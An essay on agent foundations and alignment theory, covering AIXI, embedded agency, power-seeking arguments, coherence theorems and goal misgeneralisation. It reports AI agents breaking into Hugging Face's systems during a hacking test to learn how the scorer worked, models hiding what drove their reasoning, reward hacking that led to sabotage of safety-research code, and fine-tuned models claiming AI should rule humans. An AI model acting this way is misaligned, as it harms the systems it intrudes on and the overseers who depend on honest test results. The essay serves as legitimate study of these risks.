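In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of their hacking skills. They might have been trying to steal the test's answers or to find out how its scoring program worked, and either motive would explain the break-in. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring program worked. It had examined the agents' reasoning and collaboration as well as their actions, and the agents had left many messages to one another.

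What agents say about their reasons is useful evidence of their motive, but it doesn't reveal the motive directly. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's stated reasoning can omit what influenced it. When they arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always "A", models became more likely to answer "A" to a new question, and then justified the answer without mentioning the pattern. Friedman and Duede add that a system may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Messages between agents are probably better evidence than explanations given to people afterwards, because other agents acted on the messages, which therefore helped cause the attack. But because the agents read one another's messages, a motive that hundreds of them repeat may have come from only a few.

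A further experiment could test METR's conclusion without relying on anything the agents wrote. In a sealed copy of the test, researchers could make the answers easy to reach and the scoring program harder to reach, then see which one the agents tried to get.

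## What can be learned from ideal agents that do not exist?

No computer could run AIXI, the best-known ideal agent in agent foundations, so researchers can't watch what it does, as they could watch the agents in the Hugging Face test by rerunning it in a sealed copy. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter constructed AIXI in 2000 from two existing theories. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains that an agent that knows the relevant probabilities can use decision theory to find the best action, while an agent that doesn't know them can use Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction to get probabilities.

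AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI performs an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. AIXI assumes that some computer program generates the environment, but doesn't know which one. It therefore considers every possible program, discards those that conflict with its experience so far, and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. At step k it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step m:

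aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that outputs the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ … aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over the environment's possible responses and maximising over AIXI's possible actions, working back from the final step to the present.

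Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, and AIXI can pull either of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right lever gives nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the other, which is two bits longer. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI's credences are 0.8 and 0.2. With one pull remaining, it chooses the left lever, since the right one has an expected reward of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With ten pulls remaining, it tries the right lever first. If that gives a reward, AIXI keeps pulling it and collects 30 in total. If not, it switches to the left lever and collects 9. The expected total is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, compared with 10 for pulling the left lever every time. An agent that counts later rewards will therefore sometimes explore, even if its formula has no separate term for curiosity.

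Shane Legg and Hutter used the same idea to define a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the reward it would collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of this measure, which AIXI reaches by definition. Hutter called the theory parameter-free, but the weights depend on the choice of universal computer, in effect a programming language, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. If the program with the generous right lever were two bits shorter than the other in the chosen language, AIXI would pull that lever even with only one pull left.

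To compute the weights exactly, a machine would have to determine every program's output, but some programs run for ever without it becoming clear whether they will output anything more. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. A computer could at best make a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but it could never tell that they had settled.

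### An agent outside its world

AIXI has also been useful for showing what it leaves out about real agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who, like every real person and machine, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. That world is bigger than she is, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can contain copies of her, and events in it can change how she thinks.

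AIXI is guaranteed to do well, under some assumptions, in every computable environment. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so the guarantee doesn't cover an environment that contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs played chess, the true description of each one's environment wouldn't be among the programs it considers.

Choosing is also hard to define for an agent that can reason about itself as part of the world. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. If it knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns a probability of zero to taking the $5. Calculating what it would expect to get if it took the $5 then means dividing zero by zero.

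Demski and Garrabrant describe another agent that avoids probabilities and relies on proofs. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks foolproof, but if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The statement that misleads it is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and the argument goes like this:

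1. Suppose this statement has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the $5.
2. The statement is then true. The agent does get $5, and it doesn't take the $10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so it is true that if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0.
3. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever you can prove this about a statement, you can prove the statement itself.
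5. So the statement does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

People can take the $10, and nobody is predicting that robots will fail to. Roussos's modeller would dismiss an absurd result like this as an artefact and keep using the model. Demski and Garrabrant are more interested in the absurdity itself, because it exposes a fault in a procedure that seemed to compare two actions sensibly. We still lack a good account of how an agent should think about an action that it can prove it won't take. We learn something about theories of choice from this result, but we would need further evidence to show that any particular machine has the fault.

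"Embedded Agency" divides what AIXI leaves out into four problems: how an agent can compare actions from inside the world, model a world bigger than itself, build a more intelligent successor that will respect its goals, and stop its own parts from working against each other. As an example of the last problem, an agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent to raise money. If the sub-agent wants only money, it might propose profitable plans that would destroy the world.

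An obvious repair is to make AIXI treat its own actions as part of the world and predict them with the same programs it uses to predict its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this version joint AIXI and test it on a very simple environment, which returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this pattern. But an adversary chooses the actions in their proof, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. They also prove that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 enables the predictor to learn any computable deterministic environment. The usual assumption was therefore partly right, and it is still unknown whether joint AIXI would behave sensibly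 in practice.

Another repair gives AIXI a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. AIXI can then consider environments that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is underrated, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory applies to a machine that improves itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further and modelled an agent as just some of the bits in the universe's memory. Their model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

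### Would almost any agent want power?

Some researchers expect advanced AI to seek power whatever its final goals, because power helps with nearly all of them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines this claim using an agent whose goals he deliberately leaves unspecified. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events with at least three possible final outcomes. It always follows a strategy with the highest expected utility and picks at random between equally good options.

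Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random and makes only three assumptions about the draw. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility. Every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's. The agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the final outcomes. "Wide" could mean several things, and he proves a different result for each. In the last two rows of the table, the comparison ignores which outcome is which, so the power to get Oslo counts the same as the power to get Rome.

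| Why position A gives more power than position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Chooses A more often than B |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, plus small changes to it in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers everything that B offers and more, once we swap some outcomes | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| A offers everything that B offers plus small changes in every direction, once we swap some outcomes | Chooses A more often than B |

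Suppose the agent will end up in Paris, Rome or Oslo. One ticket lets it choose between Paris and Rome, and another lets it choose among all three. If its favourite is Oslo, it takes the three-city ticket. Otherwise the two tickets are equally good and it tosses a coin. Ignoring ties, Oslo is its favourite a third of the time, so it takes the three-city ticket with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

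Now suppose one ticket assigns the city by a fair draw, while another lets the agent first move 10 percentage points of probability from any city to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all the cities prefers the second ticket and will accept some risk to get it. For example, if an agent values the three cities at 1, 0.5 and 0, the fair draw is worth 0.5 and the adjusted draw 0.6, so it would accept up to a one in six chance of going straight to its least favourite city.

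The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that it's easy to define power in a way that makes its usefulness trivial. Tarsney agrees that his first results are elementary, but thinks they support some more specific claims. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, while one that survives can get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and usually has other options too. Free information never narrows an agent's options either, because it can ignore what it learns. (This makes information worth having for an expected-utility maximiser. Buchak's cautious agent, who took the certain million in the Allais choices, could have reason to refuse it.)

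The bigger difficulty is that in most real choices, neither position offers everything the other does. Suppose one ticket lets the agent rule out a city and then draws evenly between the other two. A second ticket lets it pick a city to have a probability of 3/5, while the others get 1/5 each. An agent that values the cities at 1, 1 and 0 gets 1 from the first ticket, by ruling out the bad city, and 0.8 from the second. An agent that values them at 1, 0 and 0 gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. To predict which ticket most agents would take, we have to know whether they are generally easy or hard to please. Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents without more information about where their goals come from.

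Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do no better, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about an AI system with a good chance of dominating everyone else, and much less informative about one with rivals of similar strength.

To apply the results to a real system, somebody would have to show that:

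- it maximises the expected value of one utility function, and expects to go on doing so;
- it cares about final outcomes and has no strong aversion to seizing power as such;
- one of its options gives it more power than the others in one of the senses in the table;
- its goals come from a process that favours no outcome in advance, at least for the results that involve swapping outcomes.

The last condition looks implausible, since developers train AI systems precisely to favour some outcomes over others. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real systems are anything like random. Gehrlein's result about voting cycles collapsed when some rankings were slightly more likely than others, but not all of Tarsney's results depend on the condition. An agent that can adjust the draw in every direction will want to do so unless it is indifferent to everything, whether its goals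 came from chance or from training. But this result covers very few real choices, and the results that cover more of them need the symmetry.

An agent can want power without wanting to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

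### Momentum, fitness and the bystander effect

Hutter wrote in 2012 that he saw no reason why ideal rational behaviour shouldn't have a simple description from which most features of intelligence follow. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who was sceptical of this general outlook, named it "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki.

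In Ngo's terms, a realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like reproductive fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but Ngo argued that biologists can't do this for fitness, because it depends on practically everything about an organism's body, genes and surroundings. He didn't count AIXI as evidence for realism because, although its formula is short, it works by brute force. He thought it was no more a simple theory of intelligence than physics is a simple theory of biology.

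Ngo later explained his doubt by comparing limiting cases in physics and biology. Einstein learned a lot from thought experiments about extreme speeds, but it isn't clear that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived for ever or had unlimited offspring. "Perfect fitness" may not even make sense. If perfect rationality is like perfect fitness, we shouldn't expect to learn much from it about the AI systems we are worried about.

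Demski replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this hardly affected the case for studying it. Fitness is messy, but biologists were still right to want a theory of evolution. He also denied that agent foundations was mainly about the limit of perfect rationality. Its researchers had inherited that ideal from decision theory, and were trying to break it down and fit it into the physical world. Ngo answered that this would achieve little if the starting point was incoherent. Demski thought it had already proved useful, since even rough versions of probability and expected value help people with gambles and statistics.

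One contributor to the debate thought that fitness was the wrong concept to contrast with momentum, because biologists have useful mathematics for fitness, even though their models assume things like perfectly separate generations. A better contrast would be the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Someone who thinks a theory of rationality could never be more precise than that has more reason to give up on the mathematics.

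Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, was more concerned with how much anyone could build on an imprecise theory. Programmers can write a search engine without thinking about logic gates, because each layer of a computer behaves almost exactly as the layer above it requires. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to it, for example that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah expected any theory of rationality to be imprecise, and thought MIRI's research was too far from machine learning in practice for such a theory to help.

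Demski pointed to kin selection, a substantial theory that biologists built on fitness. He added that computer-security experts don't need an exact model of every attacker and instead look for an argument with a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system somebody actually builds. This demand is reasonable, but Tarsney's conditions show how hard it is to meet, even for an argument as short as his.

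Rice and Manheim (2022) call the attempt to design highly reliable agents, which MIRI championed, one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, tried to identify what the controversy is about, but the wiki still describes this as disputed. Ngo has since come to accept something close to the realism he criticised, and thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

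### Can mathematics do without experiments?

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends studying agents almost entirely through mathematics. He likens being asked what experiments he has planned to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist, building one would be too dangerous, and in his view existing AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. He thinks he already has enough information about agents from living among them for decades, but lacks an understanding of it.

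His model is the theory of computation. Archimedes couldn't have produced it, because nothing in his life would have suggested the right concepts. But once people had the concept of a computing machine, they could prove a great deal about computation without running experiments. They designed programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could run them, and much of the theory of quantum computing also came before the machines.

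Altair adds that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Commenters on the essay objected that Turing was trying to solve a pure mathematics problem posed by David Hilbert. If they are right, the example still shows that a theory of machines can be developed without experiments, but it is weaker evidence for Altair's other hope, that people who set out to understand a real phenomenon can find the right mathematics for it.

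In the longest critical comment, a commenter asks what Altair's theory can explain about humans, who are at least sometimes agents, and about current AI models, on which anyone can run cheap experiments. If it doesn't apply to either, the critic asks, why expect it to apply to the first powerful AI? The critic also thinks that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Mathematicians have invented many elegant structures, and we mostly hear about the few that turned out to describe something. Another commenter replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thinkers such as Galileo, Einstein and Turing developed some of the most important concepts in science largely by reasoning. The critic answered that scientists learned from later experiments which of those concepts to keep.

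Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, but doesn't have a theory to test yet. He has worked on one for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised to need several more years. He wants the finished theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is a good answer to the charge that he ignores reality, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that existing models don't display the phenomenon. If the theory has to fit existing models, observing them now could help him choose between definitions of an agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eleven months after his essay also look more like what he has in mind than the models he was writing about.

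One commenter had already used the mathematics behind AIXI to predict something about trained networks. He predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without any special training, at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, which AIXI uses to weigh programs. He reports that they apparently are, though he calls the connection very loose. The result concerns only how the models predict, not their goals or how they select actions.

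Someone else compared the field to non-Euclidean geometry. On this view, agent foundations studies a strange alternate world, not an abstraction of ours, where agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. The agent that takes the $5 would fit in such a world. Many features of real decisions have counterparts there, and the comparison can be illuminating. The field would then not have to resemble reality, but anyone drawing conclusions about actual AI would need a separate argument for each counterpart. Other participants disagreed with the description. One said that physics students also begin with frictionless surfaces, and that the extreme idealisations reflect the current state of the mathematics. Another said that a major goal of the field is to find theories that don't need such assumptions.

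*"Bottom-up" agent foundations* proposes working in the opposite direction. Researchers would start with simple systems that already seem to optimise something, instead of starting with a highly idealised agent and gradually making it more realistic. They would model viruses, then cells, then whole organisms and perhaps societies, and try to extend the theory to powerful agents. They would have plenty of data at every stage, and could notice regularities that nobody would think to derive from axioms. A commenter on Altair's essay gives the example of Kleiber's law, which relates animals' size to how fast they use energy. Biologists observed it first, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body.

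The proposal concedes that much of a theory based on cells wouldn't apply to AI. A virus may be no more like a powerful AI system than AIXI is. But the two approaches share at least one problem. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can stop its parts from pursuing goals of their own, and an animal's body must do much the same to prevent cancer. Biologists can check a theory of how bodies do this against real tumours, which nobody can do with a theory about the sub-agents of an imaginary machine.

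## Does training push a network towards the ideal agent?

Animals whose cells compete too freely tend to die before they breed, which helps to explain why the cells in most bodies cooperate. Some researchers expect comparable pressures to gradually remove inconsistencies from AI systems until they behave like expected-utility maximisers. The usual argument is that an inconsistent agent can lose everything it has through a series of small trades.

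### Paying to go in a circle

An agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by enough to pay $1 for the option it prefers. Suppose it starts with A and $100. A dealer offers to replace A with C for $1, and the agent agrees. It then pays $1 to replace C with B, and another $1 to replace B with A. It now has A again but only $97, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

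An agent with circular preferences can lose out even without a dealer to exploit it. Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk* that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. He thinks that economic competition and natural selection both make agents more rational, because rivals take advantage of any flaw they find. But these pressures can only act on flaws that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to look for all its flaws, including undiscovered ones, and to remove them if this didn't take too many resources. Omohundro expects such a system to end up close to the rational agent of economics.

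The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader argument about waste in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten more dialysis machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved 30. If he never makes a mistake like this, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life (ignoring options that exceed his remaining budget). He might accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more than $600,000. If no option falls between those figures, any price in that range describes him equally well.

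Yudkowsky claims that if we can't describe an agent as having consistent probabilities and utilities, it must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse by the agent's own standards and would sometimes do better. He applies this to a version of the Allais choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads means you get nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, currently set to the million. Before the toss, you pay a penny to set it to the $5 million gamble. The coin lands tails, and now you would rather have the certain million, so you pay another penny to set it back.

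You could avoid this by deciding in advance to move the switch once and then leave it alone, whatever you wanted after the toss. Philosophers call people who stick to such plans resolute choosers. A resolute chooser wastes no pennies, although her preferences still violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky says his examples are only intuitive arguments for theorems that others have proved.

### From the pump to a prediction

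*AI prediction case study 5*, which examines Omohundro's argument, notes that the theorem he relies on doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. Someone who wants to predict that a trained network will avoid the money pump has to assume a good deal more:

- The network has preferences between A, B and C themselves, and doesn't simply like making swaps.
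- It meets situations in which the cycle costs it something.
- The cost lowers its score in training, or else the network notices the cost and can change itself.
- Making its preferences consistent is the easiest way to stop the losses.

The last assumption is questionable. Suppose the agent knows that the dealer will make three offers and will leave if it refuses one. Working backwards, it sees that if it ever held B, it would pay to get A. Paying to replace C with B would therefore mean replacing C with A, and it prefers C to A. It will refuse the second offer, so accepting the first gets it C for $1. It prefers that to A, so it pays once and stops. Its preferences are still cyclic, but the dealer can't keep taking its money. An agent could also avoid the pump by remembering its previous trades or refusing to deal with strangers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson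 describes a more elaborate pump that does work on agents who look ahead.

The assumption about training matters most for present systems. Training, in which an outside program adjusts the network, is closer to natural selection than to Omohundro's self-improving machine. If a cycle in the network's preferences never lowers its score on any training example, training does not directly push the network to drop the cycle. An agent that does most of its own research and development might look for such flaws, but we would still have to ask whether it would want to.

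Adam Bales examined the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails, although he thinks we can learn something from its failure about how to model advanced AI. Part of the problem is that a system can avoid exploitation in practice without being impossible to exploit. It's plausible that a capable system will learn not to lose money in the ways that people actually try to take it. But to be sure that it satisfied the axioms everywhere, we would need it to avoid losses in every possible sequence of offers, including those too strange for anyone ever to make. Protecting against those has no obvious benefit and might take a lot of computation.

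### Consistent, but about what?

Rohin Shah accepts much of the argument from exploitation. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he says we should expect powerful agents to appear coherent to us, because they could notice any failure that we could. But he denies that coherence by itself tells us whether an agent will pursue goals in the ordinary, worrying sense, since some utility function fits even a stone rolling downhill.

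Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives two replies. First, coherence might make some behaviours much more common than others even if it rules none out, and we care about what is likely as well as what is possible. Second, a program can look coherent from outside without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this. But if the program contains something like a preference for saving money and a preference for better memberships, and weighs them differently in each decision, then it has a reason to change by its own standards, and it will behave differently once it does.

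Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. An agent might reform itself, a designer or training process aimed at success might favour coherent agents, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She thinks reforms will usually leave an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before, but wasting less. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls.

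I find her second reply harder to apply to networks than to programs with labelled preferences, because it requires the network to contain something that its behaviour fails to satisfy.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also allows that an entity without preferences of the right kind might face no pressure to become coherent. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, but it evidently hasn't been strong enough to make humans consistent about the Allais choices.

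Defenders of the exploitation argument can add that many AI systems learn from rewards for results. If a program earns points only for finishing a task, training will remove behaviour that runs in circles, even if some exotic utility function would favour it. This is a good reply, but the rewards explain the result. Even without a theorem about coherence, a developer who rewards outcomes should expect a system that is good at bringing them about. The system's behaviour also depends on which outcomes she rewards. Omohundro said that a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it unless it was designed very carefully. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years without doing this, since their training concerned only moves on a board.

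### An agent that declines to compare

Elliott Thornley also rejects the mathematical claim. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. His main example is an agent with incomplete preferences.

Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Rome with $10 of spending money to the same trip without it, but has no preference between either of these and a trip to Oslo. The agent isn't indifferent between Oslo and Rome, because if it were, an extra $10 would make it prefer Rome. Such an agent seems easy to exploit. It could start with Rome and the $10, swap that for Oslo, and then swap Oslo for Rome without the $10. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a trip it likes less than the one it started with.

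Thornley's solution is that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent may still swap Rome with $10 for Oslo, but it will then refuse plain Rome, because it gave up something better. It never has to act against a preference, and it never ends up with an option worse than one it could have kept. The rule makes choices depend on history, since an agent that began with Oslo could accept plain Rome, but it's hard to see why that should be irrational.

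John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences may still miss out on gains. They treat the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose tomorrow's trade will either give one member 3 units of what it wants and leave the other 1 unit worse off, or do the reverse, with equal probability. In either case, the member who would lose vetoes the trade. But if both members agree today to let the trade through, each can expect a gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. Deals like this would gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. The argument is persuasive for a committee that can foresee its trades and bind itself to a deal, but a network that answers questions in separate conversations can't make such deals unless training has in effect built them in.

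Developers may even want to keep gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley has proposed training agents to lack preferences between being shut down sooner and later, so that they won't spend resources on affecting when it happens. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested a version of this proposal with small networks that moved around a grid. An agent could press a button to make an episode last longer, and the researchers reduced its reward each time it chose the same length again within a series of episodes. It learned to vary the length at random and still collected coins effectively at whichever length it chose. These agents were far simpler than a powerful AI system, but the experiment shows that training doesn't always favour complete preferences, because the outcome depends on what developers reward.

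### From success to inner structure

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme on what he calls selection theorems. Such a theorem starts with a broad class of environments and a process that selects for some kind of success, such as evolution, training or making profits. It then describes properties of the agents that the process will favour, ideally including how they work inside as well as what they do.

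Suppose some investors make repeated bets at even odds and win each bet with probability 0.6. Those who maximise their expected money stake everything every time. After ten rounds they have on average about six times what they started with, but all of that money belongs to the 0.6% who won every bet. Investors who stake a fifth of their money each time typically grow about 2% richer per round, and John Kelly showed in 1956 that no other fraction gives faster typical growth. In the long run, nearly all the money will belong to investors who behave as though their utility were the logarithm of their wealth.

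Here selection does produce a particular utility function, a logarithmic one, at least as a description of how the survivors bet. But somebody who always bets a fifth out of superstition does just as well as somebody who calculates that fraction, so we can't infer from the result how the survivors make their decisions. To learn about inner structure, we should look at success that no fixed habit could achieve.

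Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt did this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Consider an agent that looks at a barometer and decides whether to take an umbrella. It can do well by relying on the correlation between low readings and rain. But if somebody sets the barometer by hand, and tells the agent so, it will do well only if it ignores the reading. If somebody changes how often low pressure brings rain, it has to adjust in another way. Richens and Everitt consider agents that cope with a large set of such changes. Their conditions are roughly these:

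- The agent's decision affects its payoff but not the other relevant variables, as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.
- The best decision isn't the same under every change.
- The agent knows which change has happened, and its expected payoff always stays close to the best possible.

They prove that in almost all environments of this kind, such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its payoff, including which variables influence which, and how strongly. The closer the agent's decisions are to perfect, the more accurate the model, and an agent that always makes the best decision has a perfect one. The proof extracts the model by mixing different changes in varying proportions and finding the point at which the agent's decision flips. The experimenter found 0.6 for the book in the same way, but she used known odds to find the utilities,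 whereas the proof uses known payoffs to find the probabilities.

In 2025 Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Anyone who knows how the agent acts for every goal can then calculate approximately how the environment works. For a given level of reliability, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

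For example, the method can be applied to a lever that rings a bell on 30% of pulls. The agent must pull the lever ten times, after declaring whether it will aim for at most k rings or more than k. With k = 2, the chance of more than two rings is about 62%, so a good agent declares for "more". With k = 3, the chance of at most three is about 65%, so it declares for "at most". The switch between k = 2 and k = 3 shows that the agent treats the probability of a ring as about 0.3. A hundred pulls would give a finer estimate. The method doesn't work for agents that only have to think one step ahead, which can provably do perfectly well without a model.

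These are about the best selection theorems available, and they show that the agent has something resembling beliefs. They also avoid the problem in the umbrella example, where the woman's choices fitted many combinations of credence and utility, because they fix the payoffs from the start. For the same reason, they can't show which utility function the agent has. The agent with the lever aims for many rings or few, as instructed. Its ability to pursue any goal well shows that it understands its environment, but isn't evidence that it wants anything in particular.

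A model of the environment can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the agent has a distinct part that holds its beliefs about the environment. One could recover the same model from a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal. A network with limited space can't store such a table and probably has to represent the environment more compactly. Researchers would still need to look inside the network and alter it, as they did with Othello-GPT, to find out whether it has a part that does this.

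### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play it, rewarding them for getting the coin. The coin was at the far right end of every training level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the networks mostly ignored it. They still avoided the monsters, jumped the gaps and ran to the end of the level. If they touched the coin on the way, it seemed to be by accident.

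In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always happened together. If the coin has a utility of w and the end of the level has a utility of 1 − w, every value of w from 0 to 1 leads to the same behaviour and reward on the training levels. An agent could satisfy all the axioms with any of these values, so pressure towards coherence wouldn't favour the coin either. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, because the network's skills carry over to the new levels but its apparent goal isn't the one the designers intended.

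The researchers found the same problem in other games, including one where a network needed keys to open chests and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied plenty of keys and few chests, the network kept collecting keys it could never use. It had arguably learned to pursue keys as an end rather than as a means to the reward. In CoinRun, the researchers could reduce the problem by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. This works as long as someone has thought of the relevant difference between training and later conditions, which is easy for a coin's position but harder for a quality such as honesty.

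Shah and other researchers at DeepMind got a more surprising result from a language model, also in 2022. They showed it dialogues in which the assistant asked for the values of two unknown quantities and then worked out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing information and with always asking something.

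In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that it didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes claimed that AI should rule over humans. In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. Models trained on these examples gave almost no harmful or hostile answers.

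Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar later that year with reinforcement learning. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. As it learned to cheat, it began to behave badly elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research about 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

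In both comparisons, the models learned to produce much the same output on the training tasks but behaved differently elsewhere. So the rewarded behaviour alone didn't determine their dispositions. It also mattered whether that behaviour, in its context, would plausibly come from a malicious assistant or from one doing as the user asked. This is more structure than CoinRun had, and developers can make some use of it. But it comes from the text the models were trained on earlier, not from the axioms of rational choice.

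### Predicting words and choosing actions

Language models are first trained to predict text, and Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this pulls them away from the ideal agent. A model outputs either the word it gives the highest probability or one sampled according to its probabilities. But the most likely answer to a question about what to do may not be the best thing to do, and Goldstein thinks this difference makes language models exploitable.

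In his main example, someone asks a model to choose between A and B, then between B and C, and then between C and A, in separate conversations. The model spreads its probability over several possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

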